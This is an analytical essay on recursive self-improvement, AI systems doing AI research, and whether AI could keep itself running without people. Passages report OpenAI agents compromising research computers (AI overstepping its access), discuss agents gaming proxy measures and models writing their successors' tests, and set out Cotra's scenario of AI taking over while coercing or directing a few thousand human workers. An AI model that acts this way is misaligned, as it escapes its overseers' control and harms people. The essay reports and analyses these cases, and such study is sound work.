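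Most things people want don't come with an automatic check. An exam measures part of knowing Spanish, but a tutor that learned only to raise the mark might drill past papers and never hold a conversation. A health assistant that learned to maximise hours of sleep could recommend sedatives. In Go, winning is the aim itself, but exam marks and hours of sleep only stand in for what people want. The better an agent gets at raising these measurements, the more that difference matters.

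Silver and Sutton acknowledge part of this problem. They write that earlier game-playing systems never moved from closed problems with precise rewards to open-ended ones with many, seemingly ill-defined rewards. They propose making the reward adjustable. A second neural network would choose and combine measurements to suit the user's goal, and would gradually correct those choices based on the user's satisfaction. If the tutor's student complained about the endless past papers, the network would start to give conversation more weight.

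This answer is reasonable when users can tell that something has gone wrong, but weaker when the harm is slow or hard to see, as with a treatment whose side effects take ten years to appear. Silver and Sutton accept that it can't guarantee that an agent's aims will match what people want, and that agents acting alone for long periods give people fewer chances to step in. The agent would need far fewer human examples, but people would still set its goal, judge the result, and often be part of the experience it learns from, as when someone tells a cooking assistant whether a cake was good.

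Experience from the physical world is also slow to gather. AlphaGo Zero could play millions of games in three days, but a ten-year drug trial can't be sped up in the same way. Silver and Sutton think this could naturally limit how fast AI improves itself. The limit would be weakest in fields such as programming, where most experiments run on computers.

Both men are now trying to apply the argument. Silver founded Ineffable Intelligence, a London company that wants to build superintelligence with the methods that worked in games. Kahn (2026), in *Ineffable Intelligence adds six "cofounders"*, put its value at $5 billion in September 2026. Stanciuc (2026), in *AlphaGo’s David Silver puts his superintelligence bet on Google Cloud*, reported that Google would provide the company's computing infrastructure, using Nvidia chips.

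Sutton founded Oak Lab in July 2026 with Khurram Javed, a former student. In Sequoia Capital's *Why AI Models Stop Learning, and How to Start It Again*, the two call synthetic data "a big mistake". They think the world is far too complex for any simulator to capture, and that an agent has to keep updating what it knows. Absolute Zero doesn't really contradict them, since running a short Python program involves very little of the world's complexity.

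Sutton's design, OaK (short for "options and knowledge"), would let an agent invent its own subproblems and learn skills for solving them. The agent would still learn from a reward, so choosing subproblems wouldn't by itself give it a final goal of its own. According to Hu (胡, 2026) in *图灵奖得主理查德·萨顿*, Sutton said in a July talk that nobody can build the full design yet and that AI with general, human-level abilities might take another five, ten or even twenty years.

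## AI systems that do AI research

The language model in Absolute Zero set its own exercises, but people wrote the training method, tested it and decided what to try next. In automated AI research, AI systems do that work as well, designing, training and testing new AI systems. Researchers call the process recursive self-improvement when each system helps to build a better successor.

*How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (2026) distinguishes AI taking a larger part in research from a process in which each round of improvements adds to the capacity for further improvement. In the autonomous version of this process, AI systems do much of the work of finding, testing and installing improvements, with limited human direction. These systems could still rely on human infrastructure, so automated research mainly affects whether AI needs human designers.

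### How much of the research AI does

A round of AI research starts with a question, such as whether a different mix of training text would make a model better at arithmetic. Researchers then write code to test the idea, run experiments and judge the results. Whatever works goes into training the next model, which can help with the next round. In late 2026, AI writes most of the code and does much of the experimental work, but it chooses few of the questions.

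| Step | What AI does | What people still do |
|---|---|---|
| Choose a question | Suggests next steps within a project | Set priorities and pick most of the problems |
| Write code | Writes most of it | Direct and review the work |
| Run experiments | Launches, monitors and repairs runs, often for hours | Step in when long tasks go wrong |
| Judge results | Reads logs, looks for bugs and scores outputs | Decide which results to trust and pursue |
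| Train the next model | Refines small existing models alone, and assists with the largest ones | Decide whether to scale up, pause or release |

Much of the evidence comes from the companies that build the models, which have reasons to look advanced. Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* reports that, as of May 2026, Claude wrote more than 80% of the code added to the company's codebase, up from low single digits before February 2025. The typical engineer was adding eight times as much code per day as in 2024. Anthropic concedes that this overstates the gain, because lines of code measure only quantity. In a March poll of 130 research staff, the median guess was that AI had raised their output about fourfold, which the company also thinks is somewhat too high.

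OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) reports that by mid-August its research organisation used 3.1 eight-hour days of agent work for every day of human work. Before June, the agents' total had been below the human one. Hours are a weak measure, though, because an agent that spends all night on a dead end adds as many as one that solves the problem. Over half of the successful tasks that would take a person four to eight hours needed at least one human intervention. OpenAI also found that high-level planning was still a minimal fraction of the agents' output.

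Anthropic tested how well models choose the next step in a research project. It collected 129 moments when a researcher working with Claude had taken a wrong turn, showed several models the work up to that point, and asked what they would do next. A separate copy of Claude, which could see how the session ended, compared each suggestion with the researcher's choice. Claude Opus 4.5, from November 2025, beat the researcher's choice 51% of the time, and Claude Mythos Preview, from April 2026, beat it 64% of the time. In 127 other moments, when the researcher's next move was already strong, the models' suggestions beat it only about 20% of the time. Because the first set included only moments when the researcher had chosen badly, the test is poor evidence that models choose better than people, though it is good evidence that newer models choose better than older ones.

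In some small experiments, AI does almost all of the research. In *RSI Arena* (2026), ten leading models each spent six days post-training a copy of the same base model. People supplied the base model, the computers and the task, but did not select the data or write the training code. *ZGCM-1* (2026) reports building a language model with 7 billion weights from scratch, using AI agents throughout. Nine of the main contributors rated how independently the agents had worked. They gave higher ratings for running experiments, monitoring and deployment than for designing the network and the learning algorithm, which depended more on human judgement.

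### Clark's forecast

In his May 2026 essay *Automating AI Research*, Anthropic co-founder Jack Clark put the chance of AI research with no human involvement by the end of 2028 at 60% or more. He defines this as the point when a frontier model, one of the most capable of its time, can autonomously train its own successor. His forecast is about what models will be able to do, and a company with such a model could still keep people in charge of every training run.

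Clark starts from the fact that AI systems are software. AI has become good at writing code and working through long chains of coding tasks without help. It has also improved at skills specific to AI research, such as reproducing published results and making training run faster. One agent can now supervise others, so a team of agents can divide up a large project. Clark then argues that AI research rarely needs brilliant ideas. Mostly, researchers make a working system bigger, see what breaks, fix it and make it bigger again. He concludes that AI can already automate much of AI engineering, perhaps all of it, and that companies are spending enough on automating the rest of AI research to make progress likely.

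Clark gives a 30% probability for the end of 2027, because he thinks research needs some creativity that AI had not yet shown in a major way. Combined with his 60% for the end of 2028, this implies a figure he doesn't state. If the event hasn't happened by the end of 2027, the chance that it happens in 2028 is (0.60 − 0.30) ÷ (1 − 0.30), or about 43%. Clark adds that if 2028 also passes without it, the current approach to AI probably has a fundamental deficiency that people will have to fix.

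The benchmarks he relies on show rapid progress:

| Test | What the AI has to do | Earlier result | Later result |
|---|---|---|---|
| SWE-bench | Fix real bugs in open-source software | About 2% (late 2023) | 93.9% (Claude Mythos Preview) |
| CORE-Bench | Reproduce the results of a paper from its code | 21.5% (September 2024) | 95.5% (December 2025) |
| MLE-Bench | Compete in 75 machine-learning contests | 16.9% (October 2024) | 64.4% (February 2026) |
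| Anthropic's speed test | Make the code that trains a small model run faster | 2.9 times faster (May 2025) | 52 times faster (April 2026) |
| Time horizon | Complete software tasks, half of them successfully | Tasks that take people 40 minutes (2024) | Tasks that take people about 12 hours (Claude Opus 4.6, 2026) |

The newer figures available support him. Anthropic treats the first two tests as saturated, meaning models score about as high as the tests allow. METR, an independent evaluator, put Mythos Preview's time horizon at 16 hours or more, near the limit of what its tasks can measure. On the speed test, a skilled person takes four to eight hours to make the code four times faster. Anthropic warns that the size of the gain depends on how slow the starting code was, so a 52-fold speedup on the test doesn't mean a real training run would speed up as much.

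Of Clark's comparisons, the least favorable to AI is PostTrainBench, where AI agents refine small language models. In April, the best agents scored 25% to 28%, while the versions that human researchers had made scored 51%. RSI Arena later tested the same skill, but it compared the agents with one another, so its results don't show whether they have caught up with human researchers.

Clark also co-wrote *When AI builds itself*, so the agreement between the two essays adds little evidence. METR's work is more independent. Its staff spent eleven weeks between August and October 2026 studying Anthropic's internal data and interviewing employees. According to the summary in *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (Lorica, 2026), METR found that Anthropic was improving its models on well-defined tasks at roughly twice its previous pace, and tentatively attributed about 80% of the acceleration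 to AI. On the simplest reading, AI assistance alone would have raised the pace to about 1.8 times the old one.

The estimate ranges from 1.1 to 2.9 times depending on how the benchmarks are analysed, and falls to 1.4 when the data include other companies' models. Outsiders also can't check much of it. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) reports that Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR had found most informative, saying it could help competitors.

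Even so, Ajeya Cotra, in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now* (2026), interprets the assessment as showing that Anthropic has crossed its own threshold for "dramatic acceleration". To meet that threshold, progress must be twice the fastest sustained rate from before AI contributed much, and AI must be the plausible cause. Cotra works at METR but took no part in the study. She notes that if the acceleration compounds, a naive extrapolation leads to superintelligence (AI far more capable than people) within a year, which would make Clark's forecast look cautious.

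METR found that the speed-up in research came mainly from AI helping researchers, according to a summary by Globaia. In the most important parts of training, AI could not yet achieve anything major entirely by itself, although researchers reported "signs of life".

### TasteVal: measuring the choice of experiments

Researchers use "taste" to mean a sense of which problems are worth solving, which experiments are worth running and what to conclude from them. Clark and Anthropic both treat it as one of the main things people still supply. *TasteVal* (Jaffe and Sherburn, 2026) measured the part of taste that comes after someone has chosen the problem.

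They wrote eight research tasks and kept them secret so that models couldn't learn the answers in advance. In an example they published but didn't use, the researcher gets about 5 billion tokens (words or pieces of words) of raw web text in nine languages, including spam, and has to select 500 million of them to train a small model. The model's score is its average error across the nine languages, so Zulu counts as much as Chinese, although the pool contains 12 million tokens of Zulu and 1.47 billion of Chinese. The researcher could repeat the Zulu text many times, filter the Chinese text more strictly, or try an unequal split, and has to run experiments to find out which works best.

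A model that programs well might do well on such a task without choosing good experiments. Jaffe and Sherburn therefore divided the work between two agents. The Researcher, which is the model being tested, describes each experiment in words and reads the resulting report. The Coder, which is always Claude Opus 4.8, writes and runs the program. It isn't told whether its Researcher is a model or a person. Two other AI systems monitor the messages to keep the Coder from making the research decisions.

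Twenty-four human experts, with at least two on each task, took the Researcher's place under the same conditions. Each attempt could use one Nvidia H100 chip for 40 hours, spread over no more than 120 hours. The experts could not use AI to design experiments or interpret results, but the Coder did their programming, so the comparison is between an AI researcher and a human researcher with the same AI assistant. The best human attempt at each task became the expert baseline.

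The main measure is the compute multiplier:

compute multiplier = computing time the expert needed ÷ computing time the model needed to reach the same score

If the expert took 40 hours to reach a score and the model took 20, the multiplier is 2. When the two finish with different scores, the comparison uses the lower one. Jaffe and Sherburn ran each of 20 models six times per task and averaged the results.

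GPT-4, from 2023, had a multiplier of 0.03. The best model, Claude Opus 5.5, reached 2.3, with a 95% confidence interval of 1.15 to 4.37. An average run cost $282 for Opus 5.5 and $9,123 for an expert, including salary. The multiplier of the leading models doubled about every 14 months until December 2025, then every three months.

A second measure in the same study ignores computing time and scores only the quality of the final result. On that measure, the models' scores doubled every 14.6 months throughout, with no significant acceleration. So newer models reach a given result with much less experimenting, but the best result they can reach in 40 hours has kept improving at the same rate as before. The first trend matters more for how fast research goes, and the second for whether AI can replace the people who design new systems. The second trend gives less support to a forecast of imminent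 replacement.

Dividing the work doesn't seem to have distorted the scores. Opus 4.8's multiplier was 0.80 when it did both jobs and 0.84 with a separate Coder. A more serious limitation is that each task fits on a single chip and has a clear score, which usually takes less than ten minutes to compute. A company training a frontier model works at a far larger scale and often has to invent its own measures of success.

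### Levels of self-improvement

Some researchers describe AI's share of the work with levels, since it differs from step to step. Live Science's *Could AI ever build itself?* covers a September 2026 paper by scientists in China on what it would take to develop "the last AI built by humans", a system able to create its own successors. They grade AI systems from Level 1 to Level 5 by their capacity for self-improvement. People lead most of the development at the lower levels, and the systems take over more of it at the higher levels. Each round of improvement guides the next, until new generations might need only minimal human input.

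The phrase "built by humans" refers to design. The last AI built by humans could still always need electricity from them, and minimal human input might include deciding to start the next round of development.

*The Past and Future of AI Scientists* (2026) has a scale for AI's role in scientific research in general, with each level defined by what people do. At Level 0, AI is an ordinary computing tool. At Level 1, it performs one bounded task, such as analysing a dataset. At Level 2, it links several tasks, but people intervene repeatedly. At Level 3, it selects and runs experiments by itself, but people define the question and the range of actions it can take. Above Level 3, people specify only high-level goals, resources, ethical limits and points for review.

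By these definitions, a model in TasteVal works at Level 3, because it runs its own series of experiments on a problem someone else set. The longer tasks at OpenAI, where people often step in, are closer to Level 2. The same model can therefore work at different levels on different tasks, so a claim that AI has reached a certain level means little unless the reader knows the task.

### How errors could compound

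Clark also describes how errors could compound if models trained their successors. If a method for keeping AI aligned, meaning that it behaves as its developers intend, is 99.9% accurate in each generation, its cumulative accuracy after *n* generations is 0.999 to the power of *n*. That is about 95% after 50 generations and 61% after 500.

The sum is correct, but it assumes that nothing ever corrects an error. It also assumes that the error rate stays constant. Changing either assumption changes the answer a great deal:

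| What happens to errors | Intended behaviour left after 50 generations | After 500 generations |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing corrects them (Clark's example) | 95.1% | 60.6% |
| Tests catch nine in ten new errors before the next generation | 99.5% | 95.1% |
| Each generation repairs 1% of the errors it inherits | 96.1% | 90.9% |
| Nothing corrects them, and the error rate doubles every 50 generations | 95.1% | Almost 0% |

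In the third row, the loss levels off at about 9%. At that point each generation repairs roughly as much of the behaviour as it spoils, so the share that remains correct stays near 91% however long the process runs. Even a weak repair mechanism can therefore stop the decline. The last row represents the opposite possibility, that a slightly misaligned model is worse at aligning its successor.

The row closest to reality depends on who corrects the errors. Errors should not build up unnoticed if people or fixed tests check every generation against the original intentions. But if each model writes the tests for the next, its flaws can carry over into those tests. The problem resembles model collapse, where lost details can be recovered only if someone has kept the original data.

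At six new models a year, 50 generations would take more than eight years and 500 would take more than eighty, which leaves people plenty of time to notice a decline. Clark's larger figure becomes a practical worry only if automation makes the generations far shorter, which would also leave people less time to check each one. The 99.9% is an illustration rather than a measurement, so the example doesn't show how likely such a decline is.

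### Limits of computing power

Experiments need chips, however good AI becomes at research. OpenAI's researchers each ran more experiments in August 2026 than in any month since records began in January 2025, but the company's computing power had also grown significantly, so AI agents don't account for all of the increase. OpenAI expects computing power to become a more important limit as other limits disappear. Anthropic says that chip production or the electricity grid could slow progress, and that computing power would largely determine the pace if AI did all the research.

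A researcher can get more out of the same chips by making better choices. One with a compute multiplier of 2 needs half the time on the same hardware. But choosing well also takes computing power. When Jaffe and Sherburn made Claude Opus 5.0 think for longer between experiments, it became an estimated 1.38 times as efficient, but the runs cost 53% more and the uncertainty range included no gain.

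In an economic model by Tom Cunningham and colleagues, which Jaffe and Sherburn use, such gains could keep research accelerating on a fixed supply of chips if each extra point on an index of AI capability raises research effort by more than about 15%. From the speed-ups that researchers had reported, Cunningham and colleagues put the actual figure at about 9%, below that threshold. Jaffe and Sherburn add the effect of better experiments. In their data, the compute multiplier doubles every 4.6 points, so each point makes experimental computing power about 15% more effective (ln 2 ÷ 4.6 ≈ 0.151).

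With that addition, progress sustains itself for most of the values that Cunningham and colleagues consider plausible, but only in a fully automated laboratory. If a third of the budget still pays human researchers, progress sustains itself only for the upper half of those values, and not at all once experiments take more than about 30% of spending. Jaffe and Sherburn call the calculation a naive extrapolation. It assumes that what holds for work on one chip with a clear score also holds for a frontier laboratory. The calculation's most useful result is that partial automation may fall well short of making progress self-sustaining, even when AI does most of the work.

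### The cost of checking results

Anthropic has already found that people can't review code as fast as Claude writes it. This is an instance of Amdahl's law, a rule from computing that the slowest part of a process limits the whole. If AI does 90% of the work ten times faster and people take as long as before over the remaining 10%, the total time falls to 19% of what it was (0.10 + 0.09), so research goes about five times faster. If AI did its 90% instantly, research would still go only ten times faster.

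AI could do the checking, but so far it does this unevenly. Anthropic estimated that an automated reviewer would have caught about a third of the bugs behind past failures of its Claude website. That is useful because human engineers had missed all of these bugs. According to Der Spiegel (2026), one critic, Yang, thinks AI isn't yet good enough at evaluating its own results for the process to count as genuine self-improvement.

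TasteVal offers some support for this. The best human experts first measured how much a score varied when they repeated the same training run, and later ignored any improvement smaller than that. Claude Fable 5.1 rarely repeated a run, so it had no good way to tell a real gain from luck. Jaffe and Sherburn also gave two models four of the tasks without the scoring function. The models' multipliers roughly halved, and Opus 5.0's fell from 1.12 to 0.54. Four tasks are too few for a firm conclusion, and the human experts in the comparison could see their scores.

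An automatic score can also reward the wrong thing. In RSI Arena, people compared the finished models' answers without knowing which model had written them. The model with the best score on AIME 2026, a mathematics competition, came eighth out of ten in these comparisons. An agent using only the mathematics score would have picked that model as the starting point for the next round. Silver and Sutton's language tutor faced the same difficulty, and it will persist wherever the aim is something that people value but no program can measure well.

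### The need for new ideas

AI research occasionally depends on a big new idea. Clark's examples are the transformer, which is the network design behind today's language models, and the mixture-of-experts design, which uses only part of a network for each input. In May, he thought AI could not yet produce such ideas but might not need to, because they come years apart and the work in between is ordinary engineering.

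Jaffe and Sherburn looked for new ideas in 540 of the solutions that models submitted. They used an AI system to search the literature and sort each solution into one of four classes. "Tuned" solutions followed a known recipe with adjusted settings. "Composed" ones combined known methods, and "modified" ones changed the structure of at least one method. To count as "invented", a solution had to include a component that didn't exist in the literature. None of the 540 qualified as invented, and neither did any of about 1,600 further experiments from the most successful runs.

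This is weaker evidence against Clark than it seems, because the human experts didn't invent anything either. Of their solutions, 20% were tuned, 72% composed and 8% modified. A 40-hour task on one chip probably wouldn't produce an invention like the transformer, whether humans or AI did the research. The result supports Clark's narrower point that a researcher can make considerable progress by recombining what others have published. It doesn't show whether AI could keep making progress this way for decades without human ideas to recombine.

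### People still choose the aims

At OpenAI and Anthropic, people decide what the research is for. OpenAI's staff set the priorities, judge which ideas to pursue and decide whether to scale up, pause or deploy a system. Even in Anthropic's most autonomous published project, people chose the problem, which was whether a weaker model could reliably supervise a stronger one. Two human researchers closed about 23% of the gap between the weak supervisor's performance and the best the strong model could achieve. A team of Claude agents then designed every experiment themselves and closed 97% of the gap in 800 hours of combined work. But people had also written the scoring rules, and the method didn't transfer cleanly to full-sized models.

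Yang also complains in Der Spiegel that people still tell the AI which part of the code to improve. On this view, a truly self-learning system would need only the instruction to develop a superintelligence and would work out the smaller tasks itself. Current systems fall short of that, but a research system might eventually need people only to set its goal, just as AlphaGo Zero needed people to decide at the outset that winning was good but not to choose its moves.

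People still use their control. On 20 July 2026, OpenAI temporarily shut down the service that ran its training after discovering that its agents had compromised its research computers. It also paused one kind of training on its latest models for two weeks. In August it moved its strongest model, Astra, to more secure computers, and the computing power used for models of that class fell by 59% in a week. Researchers moved about 85% of the freed computing power to other models. The restriction held for Astra but hardly reduced the total amount of training.

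Competition makes it harder for people to choose a slower pace. Anthropic expects it would slow down or pause if other leading developers verifiably did the same, but argues that stopping alone would mainly change who is in front. *OpenAI details how AI is accelerating its own work* (Kahn, 2026) reported that OpenAI's chief scientist also hoped the industry would slow down. *Is Recursive Self-Improvement Safe?* (Conitzer, 2026) treats the decision as a game in which each party chooses whether to start recursive self-improvement while another party faces the same choice. A party may start for fear of coming second, even if it would prefer that nobody start.

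## Whether AI could keep itself running if people were gone

Even if AI took over all of its own research, it would still need people to make its chips and repair its buildings. Ajeya Cotra's *Self-sufficient AI* (2026), a post from her newsletter Planned Obsolescence, offers a test of whether AI could manage without that help. An AI population is self-sufficient if it could keep making copies of itself indefinitely after every human suddenly died. Cotra counts the chips as part of the population, along with the robots and industries that make, power and repair them, so even clever software can't pass the test alone.

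### The chain from quartz to chips

The chain in Cotra's post begins with robots mining very pure quartz. Factories turn the quartz into thin silicon wafers, and lithography machines help etch circuits into them. The finished chips need a building and a power station. Trucks and ships have to connect all these places, and robots have to do all the work people now do at each one. The robots need metal, motors and batteries, which come from other mines and factories.

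All the equipment an AI depends on wears out. If a pump fails at a power station when people are gone, a robot has to find the fault and fit a new pump made in a factory, and that robot will eventually need repairs too.

Cotra also requires the AI population to grow, which repair alone would not achieve. At first, AI systems might run more copies on the same chips by making their software more efficient. Once they could no longer do this, they would need more chips, and eventually new materials and power sources. They would also have to cope with pollution from their own factories and rare dangers such as geomagnetic storms.

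A later Planned Obsolescence post divides an industry's automation into stages. Cotra calls machines "adequate" when the industry would still produce something with all the people removed. She thinks no major industry has reached this stage; for example, tractors and harvesters would sit idle without farmers. "Parity" comes when losing the AI would slow the industry more than losing the people would, and "supremacy" comes when output would rise if the people left.

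Adequacy isn't enough for self-sufficiency. Suppose an AI population runs on a million chips and a tenth of them fail every year. The factories must make 100,000 a year to replace them. If output without people fell to 50,000, the machines would be adequate, but the number of working chips would shrink and level off near 500,000.

The test also depends on what people have chosen to automate. An AI system might be able to run a power station, but if human crews were still running it when they all died, the AI might not be able to build robots to replace them before the power failed. Cotra doubts that regulation, habit or physical bottlenecks would delay automation within the AI industry by more than a couple of years once AI could do the work.

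### Two very different forecasts

Cotra thinks a self-sufficient AI population might exist within five years, and more likely than not will within ten. In 2026 she debated this with Timothy B. Lee, a journalist who has written about self-driving cars and delivery robots. In their *How Long Until AI Doesn't Need Humans?*, Lee puts the chance at under 10% within 20 years. His median estimate is 50 years, and he gives a 10% to 20% chance that it never happens.

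They are closer on software than these numbers suggest. Lee wouldn't be surprised if AI had the necessary mental abilities within ten years, but he doubts it would have enough bodies to use them, because physical technology tends to spread more slowly than people expect. Six years before the debate, he had reported on Starship, a company whose small wheeled robots delivered lunch on a university campus. The robots worked well and seemed about to appear everywhere. The company has since grown a great deal, but its robots still aren't everywhere, even though he can't think of a major hardware breakthrough they needed.

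He suspects that maintenance and thin profits held Starship's delivery robots back. That makes them a doubtful guide to a robot that could do most manual work, which would earn far more. His other example, Waymo's driverless taxis, is better. The market is large and the technology works, yet Waymo still needs years to build its fleet.

### Hands and repairs

Humanoid robots can already walk, dance and pick things up, but Lee thinks their hands are far behind human hands, which have many touch sensors and can apply exactly the right force to a fragile object. Clara Collier, who moderated the debate, cited the roboticist Rodney Brooks's argument that engineers don't yet have sensors that can record what a human hand feels, so robots lack data to learn from. She also gave the usual reply, that robots could use different senses, as self-driving cars add lidar and radar to their cameras.

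Cotra leans towards thinking that robots have adequate bodies but poor control. *How Fast Could Robot Production Scale Up?* (Denain and Rivière, 2026), a study for the research group Epoch AI, offers some evidence for this, noting that the company Physical Intelligence has performed high-precision tasks with only simple grippers. But Tesla has put roughly 50 actuators, the parts that produce movement, into each hand of its current Optimus robot. One way to test Cotra's view would be to have a person operate the robot remotely. If the person can replace a pump using the robot's hands, the hands are good enough for that job and the robot needs better control.

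AI may not need robots with good hands to keep itself running. Lee grants that cheap, reliable robots with poor hands could do most tasks, perhaps after someone had redesigned the world's machines with bigger knobs.

He worries at least as much about durability. A prototype might cost a million dollars, run for an hour or two on a battery and need repairs after a few days, whereas a human body can work for decades. Price is the smaller problem. AI Frontiers' *AGI Will Set Off an Industrial Explosion* reports that the Chinese company Unitree sells a child-sized humanoid for around $13,500. By its estimate, a $30,000 robot working around the clock in place of a $30-an-hour worker would pay for itself in six weeks. But if an elbow motor failed after one week, the robot would have earned only about $5,000, and the owner would lose money unless the repair cost less than that.

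With people gone, robots would have to do the repairs themselves. If every ten hours of robot work caused five hours of repairs, half of all their work would be repairs and the rest could go to mining or building. If it caused ten hours of repairs, the robots could only repair one another. A self-sufficient population has to stay well below that ratio, however many robots it has.

### From 10,000 robots to 100 million

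Cotra asked Lee whether robot production could be extrapolated once everybody agreed that the bodies were good enough and output was doubling every year. Lee accepted that manufacturing follows a fairly predictable curve once it gets going, but he thought repairability would remain hard to forecast. He expects going from a working prototype to 100 million or a billion robots that are cheap and easy to repair to take 10 to 20 years.

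Yearly doubling fits that range. Cotra's rough figure for current output is 10,000 humanoids a year. After ten doublings it would be 10.24 million, after thirteen 81.92 million, and after fourteen 163.84 million. The exact number of doublings needed to reach 100 million is log₂(10,000), or about 13.3. The time this takes depends heavily on the pace:

| Output doubles every | Years until output reaches 100 million a year |
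|---|---|
| 6 months | 6.6 |
| 9 months | 10.0 |
| 12 months | 13.3 |
| 24 months | 26.6 |

These figures are for output, and the number of robots in use also depends on how long each one lasts. If output doubles every year and no robot wears out, the number in use is about twice the latest year's output, so it passes 100 million about a year before annual output does. If each robot lasts one week, only about 1/52 of the year's output is working at any time, and keeping 100 million at work would take 19 doublings.

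Cotra and Lee could agree about the speed of growth and still disagree about the date, because they disagree about whether the growth has started. Cotra points out that the first doublings are already happening if today's humanoids count. Otherwise, counting doublings can't begin until someone builds a better humanoid.

Denain and Rivière estimate that manufacturers made about 16,000 humanoids in 2025 and that output had been doubling every six months. They distrust the trend because it starts from almost nothing and most buyers want the robots for research or marketing. Parts would also run short. A humanoid needs 20 to 40 reducers, gear units that let a small motor lift a heavy limb, and the present supply of the scarcest types would support only about 500,000 humanoids a year, about five doublings from the 2025 figure. More complicated hands could triple the number of reducers each robot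 needs.

They also consider a scenario in which demand for robots surges at the end of 2027 because robots have become good at manual work. They think manufacturers could clearly be making 1.5 to 3 million humanoids a year by the end of 2030, and that 5 to 10 million is plausible. If output then doubled every year, it would reach 100 million a year in 2034 from a start of 10 million, in 2035 from 5 million, and in early 2037 from 1.5 million. Cotra's forecast runs to early 2036, so if her AI population needs that many robots, robots have to become very useful soon.

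The scenario assumes that people run the factories. Making 10 million humanoids a year would take about 20 plants the size of Tesla's in Texas and roughly 40,000 to 120,000 workers. Denain and Rivière mostly leave out robots that build robots, which could speed up production later. *The Industrial Explosion* covers that case and argues that, if AI did all the mental work, robots and their factories could copy themselves about once a year using current physical technology. That supports the yearly doubling in the example, but only once production no longer needs human workers.

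Most robots in use today are not humanoids. The International Federation of Robotics (IFR, 2026) counted a record 5 million industrial robots in the world's factories in 2025. Factories installed more than 600,000 that year, 11% more than the year before and nearly 40 for every humanoid made. China alone had around 2 million in the previous year's count, according to IFR's *China Makes AI-powered Robots Core of National Strategy* (2026). At 11% growth a year, annual installations would take more than six years to double.

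These numbers fit Lee's view better than Cotra's. Lee expects companies to prefer simple robots bolted to the floor, with people to bring parts and fix breakdowns, because such robots are cheaper and last longer than humanoids. Companies can then automate a great deal and still need some human workers.

### Unwritten knowledge and rare jobs

Lee thinks that if everyone in the semiconductor industry vanished but left the machines and textbooks behind, the rest of humanity might need decades to restart the factories. Thousands of workers in Taiwan know things like which settings stop a particular machine from causing a particular fault, and much of this may not be written in any manual.

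Cotra has two answers. Companies will train AI on this knowledge while the workers are still there, because automating their jobs would be profitable. AI may also become good enough at learning that it can read the textbooks, do the work badly at first and improve by trial and error.

The first answer depends on whether the profit exists. Cotra said that the Taiwanese manufacturer TSMC isn't expanding fast enough to meet the demand she expects for AI chips. Collier said that a shortage of trained workers holds back chip-making in the United States. Lee agreed that more factories would be profitable, but supposed that most routine jobs inside them were already automated. The remaining workers would handle night-time breakdowns and other problems that call for rare expertise, which is the hardest part to automate. He said that he didn't know the industry well enough to hold a strong view.

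Cotra's second answer works only if the AI can learn faster than its hardware wears out, because trial and error in a chip factory would use up equipment and materials while the AI's existing chips were failing. Human engineers restarting the industry wouldn't face that problem, because their brains don't depend on chips.

Lee's next objection is that rare jobs are scattered across the world. Someone has to climb a telephone pole to replace a cable, or crawl under a building to connect one. A robot might do 99% of the work at a mine in Chile, but the remaining 1% still needs a person in Chile. Collier added that companies may have little reason to automate an obscure component far up the supply chain, even if the chips that depend on it are very valuable.

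Cotra expects general-purpose robots to handle the obscure physical jobs that AI would need done to keep itself running. Programmers automated arithmetic and chess one at a time, but language models learned coding, conversation and essay writing at about the same time, from very broad training. If physical skills follow the same pattern, nobody will have to design a separate robot for each job.

That is a good answer to Collier's point about incentives, but it depends on how well the robots work, so the argument about hands and durability applies again. Lee may be overcounting the industries needed, because he includes everything a modern civilisation makes. An AI population could abandon farms, hospitals and clothing factories and keep only the industries that lead to chips, power and robots, though there are still a great many of those.

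### Machines that grow

AI might not need humanoids. Cotra can imagine highly intelligent systems directing people and robots in laboratory research that produces tiny, partly biological, self-copying machines. Her original post describes AI eventually running inside something like bacteria, which could replicate within hours using common elements such as carbon and oxygen. A reader commenting on *The Industrial Explosion* proposes larger biological robots, and notes that fruit flies can double their total mass every one to three days without a global supply chain.

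Lee uses biology to argue the other way. Engineers have built aircraft that outdo birds in some respects, but they are far from building a bird that lands on a branch and uses as little energy as a real one. A cut finger heals, but no manufacturer knows how to make a steel hand do that. He accepts that a sufficiently intelligent AI would probably find a way, but thinks it might take decades and quite different technology.

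Living things prove that machines of this sort are physically possible, and that a population can grow without a chain of mines and factories. Their existence doesn't show how hard it is to design such a machine from scratch, let alone one that can run an AI model. Cotra says only that she finds it hard to argue that the probability is very low. Anyone who thinks AI could soon be far more intelligent than people will give this route more weight than Lee does, and counting robots won't resolve that disagreement.

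### A small number of directed workers

Cotra and Lee agree that AI could keep itself running with a limited number of people well before it could do so with none. Cotra describes a thousand unskilled workers wearing head cameras and earpieces through which an AI tells them what to do. The AI supplies the expertise, so the workers only need to do the physical work. Lee thinks this could be possible in theory a decade or more before robots can do everything cheaply, though he hopes people wouldn't put up with it.

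*The Industrial Explosion* also expects AI-directed human labour to come before fully automatic factories, because it requires better AI but no better robots.

Lee and Cotra differ on how many workers it would take to keep AI running. Lee first suggests tens of millions, because of all the scattered jobs, and later says he doesn't know the figure but is sure it's more than thousands. Cotra thinks an AI civilisation of reasonable size would need millions of bodies, but that perhaps only thousands would have to be human. She guesses that today's AI population depends on tens of millions of people.

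The number of workers matters because it would be very hard to force tens of millions of people in different countries to keep an AI running. A few hundred or a few thousand might be coerced, or enough of them might help willingly. Cotra's post adds that AI could plausibly take over the world and keep control while still relying on people for important physical tasks.

She therefore wants someone to map the whole chain, recording what people and robots do at TSMC, in power stations and everywhere else, and to track how many people AI needs each year. She would also watch the quality of robot hands, the number of humanoids made, and progress in robots that can adapt to small changes around them. If general-purpose robotics stagnated over the next few years, she would push back her forecast for the robot route.

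Lee would watch much the same things, with more attention to cost and ease of repair. He would take a rapid rise in the number of humanoids, even mediocre ones, as a sign that he was wrong. If robotics advanced quickly but companies still bought few humanoids, he would conclude that people remained essential. Cotra, by contrast, would count any machine that took over human tasks in the chain as progress. Her map would be the better measure, because it would show directly whether specialised machines were replacing the last workers or just giving them more to look after.

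### The argument that AI will always need people

Some people argue that AI will never be able to keep itself running without people, or will keep people anyway, because they have something it can't replace. In 2012, while preparing a survey of the risks of advanced AI, Kaj Sotala looked for versions of this argument and at first had only two. One was Samuel Butler's idea that machines need people to help them reproduce. The other was the philosopher J. R. Lucas's argument that people can recognise the truth of certain mathematical statements that a given machine can't prove. Even if Lucas was right, an AI probably wouldn't need those statements to run a power station.

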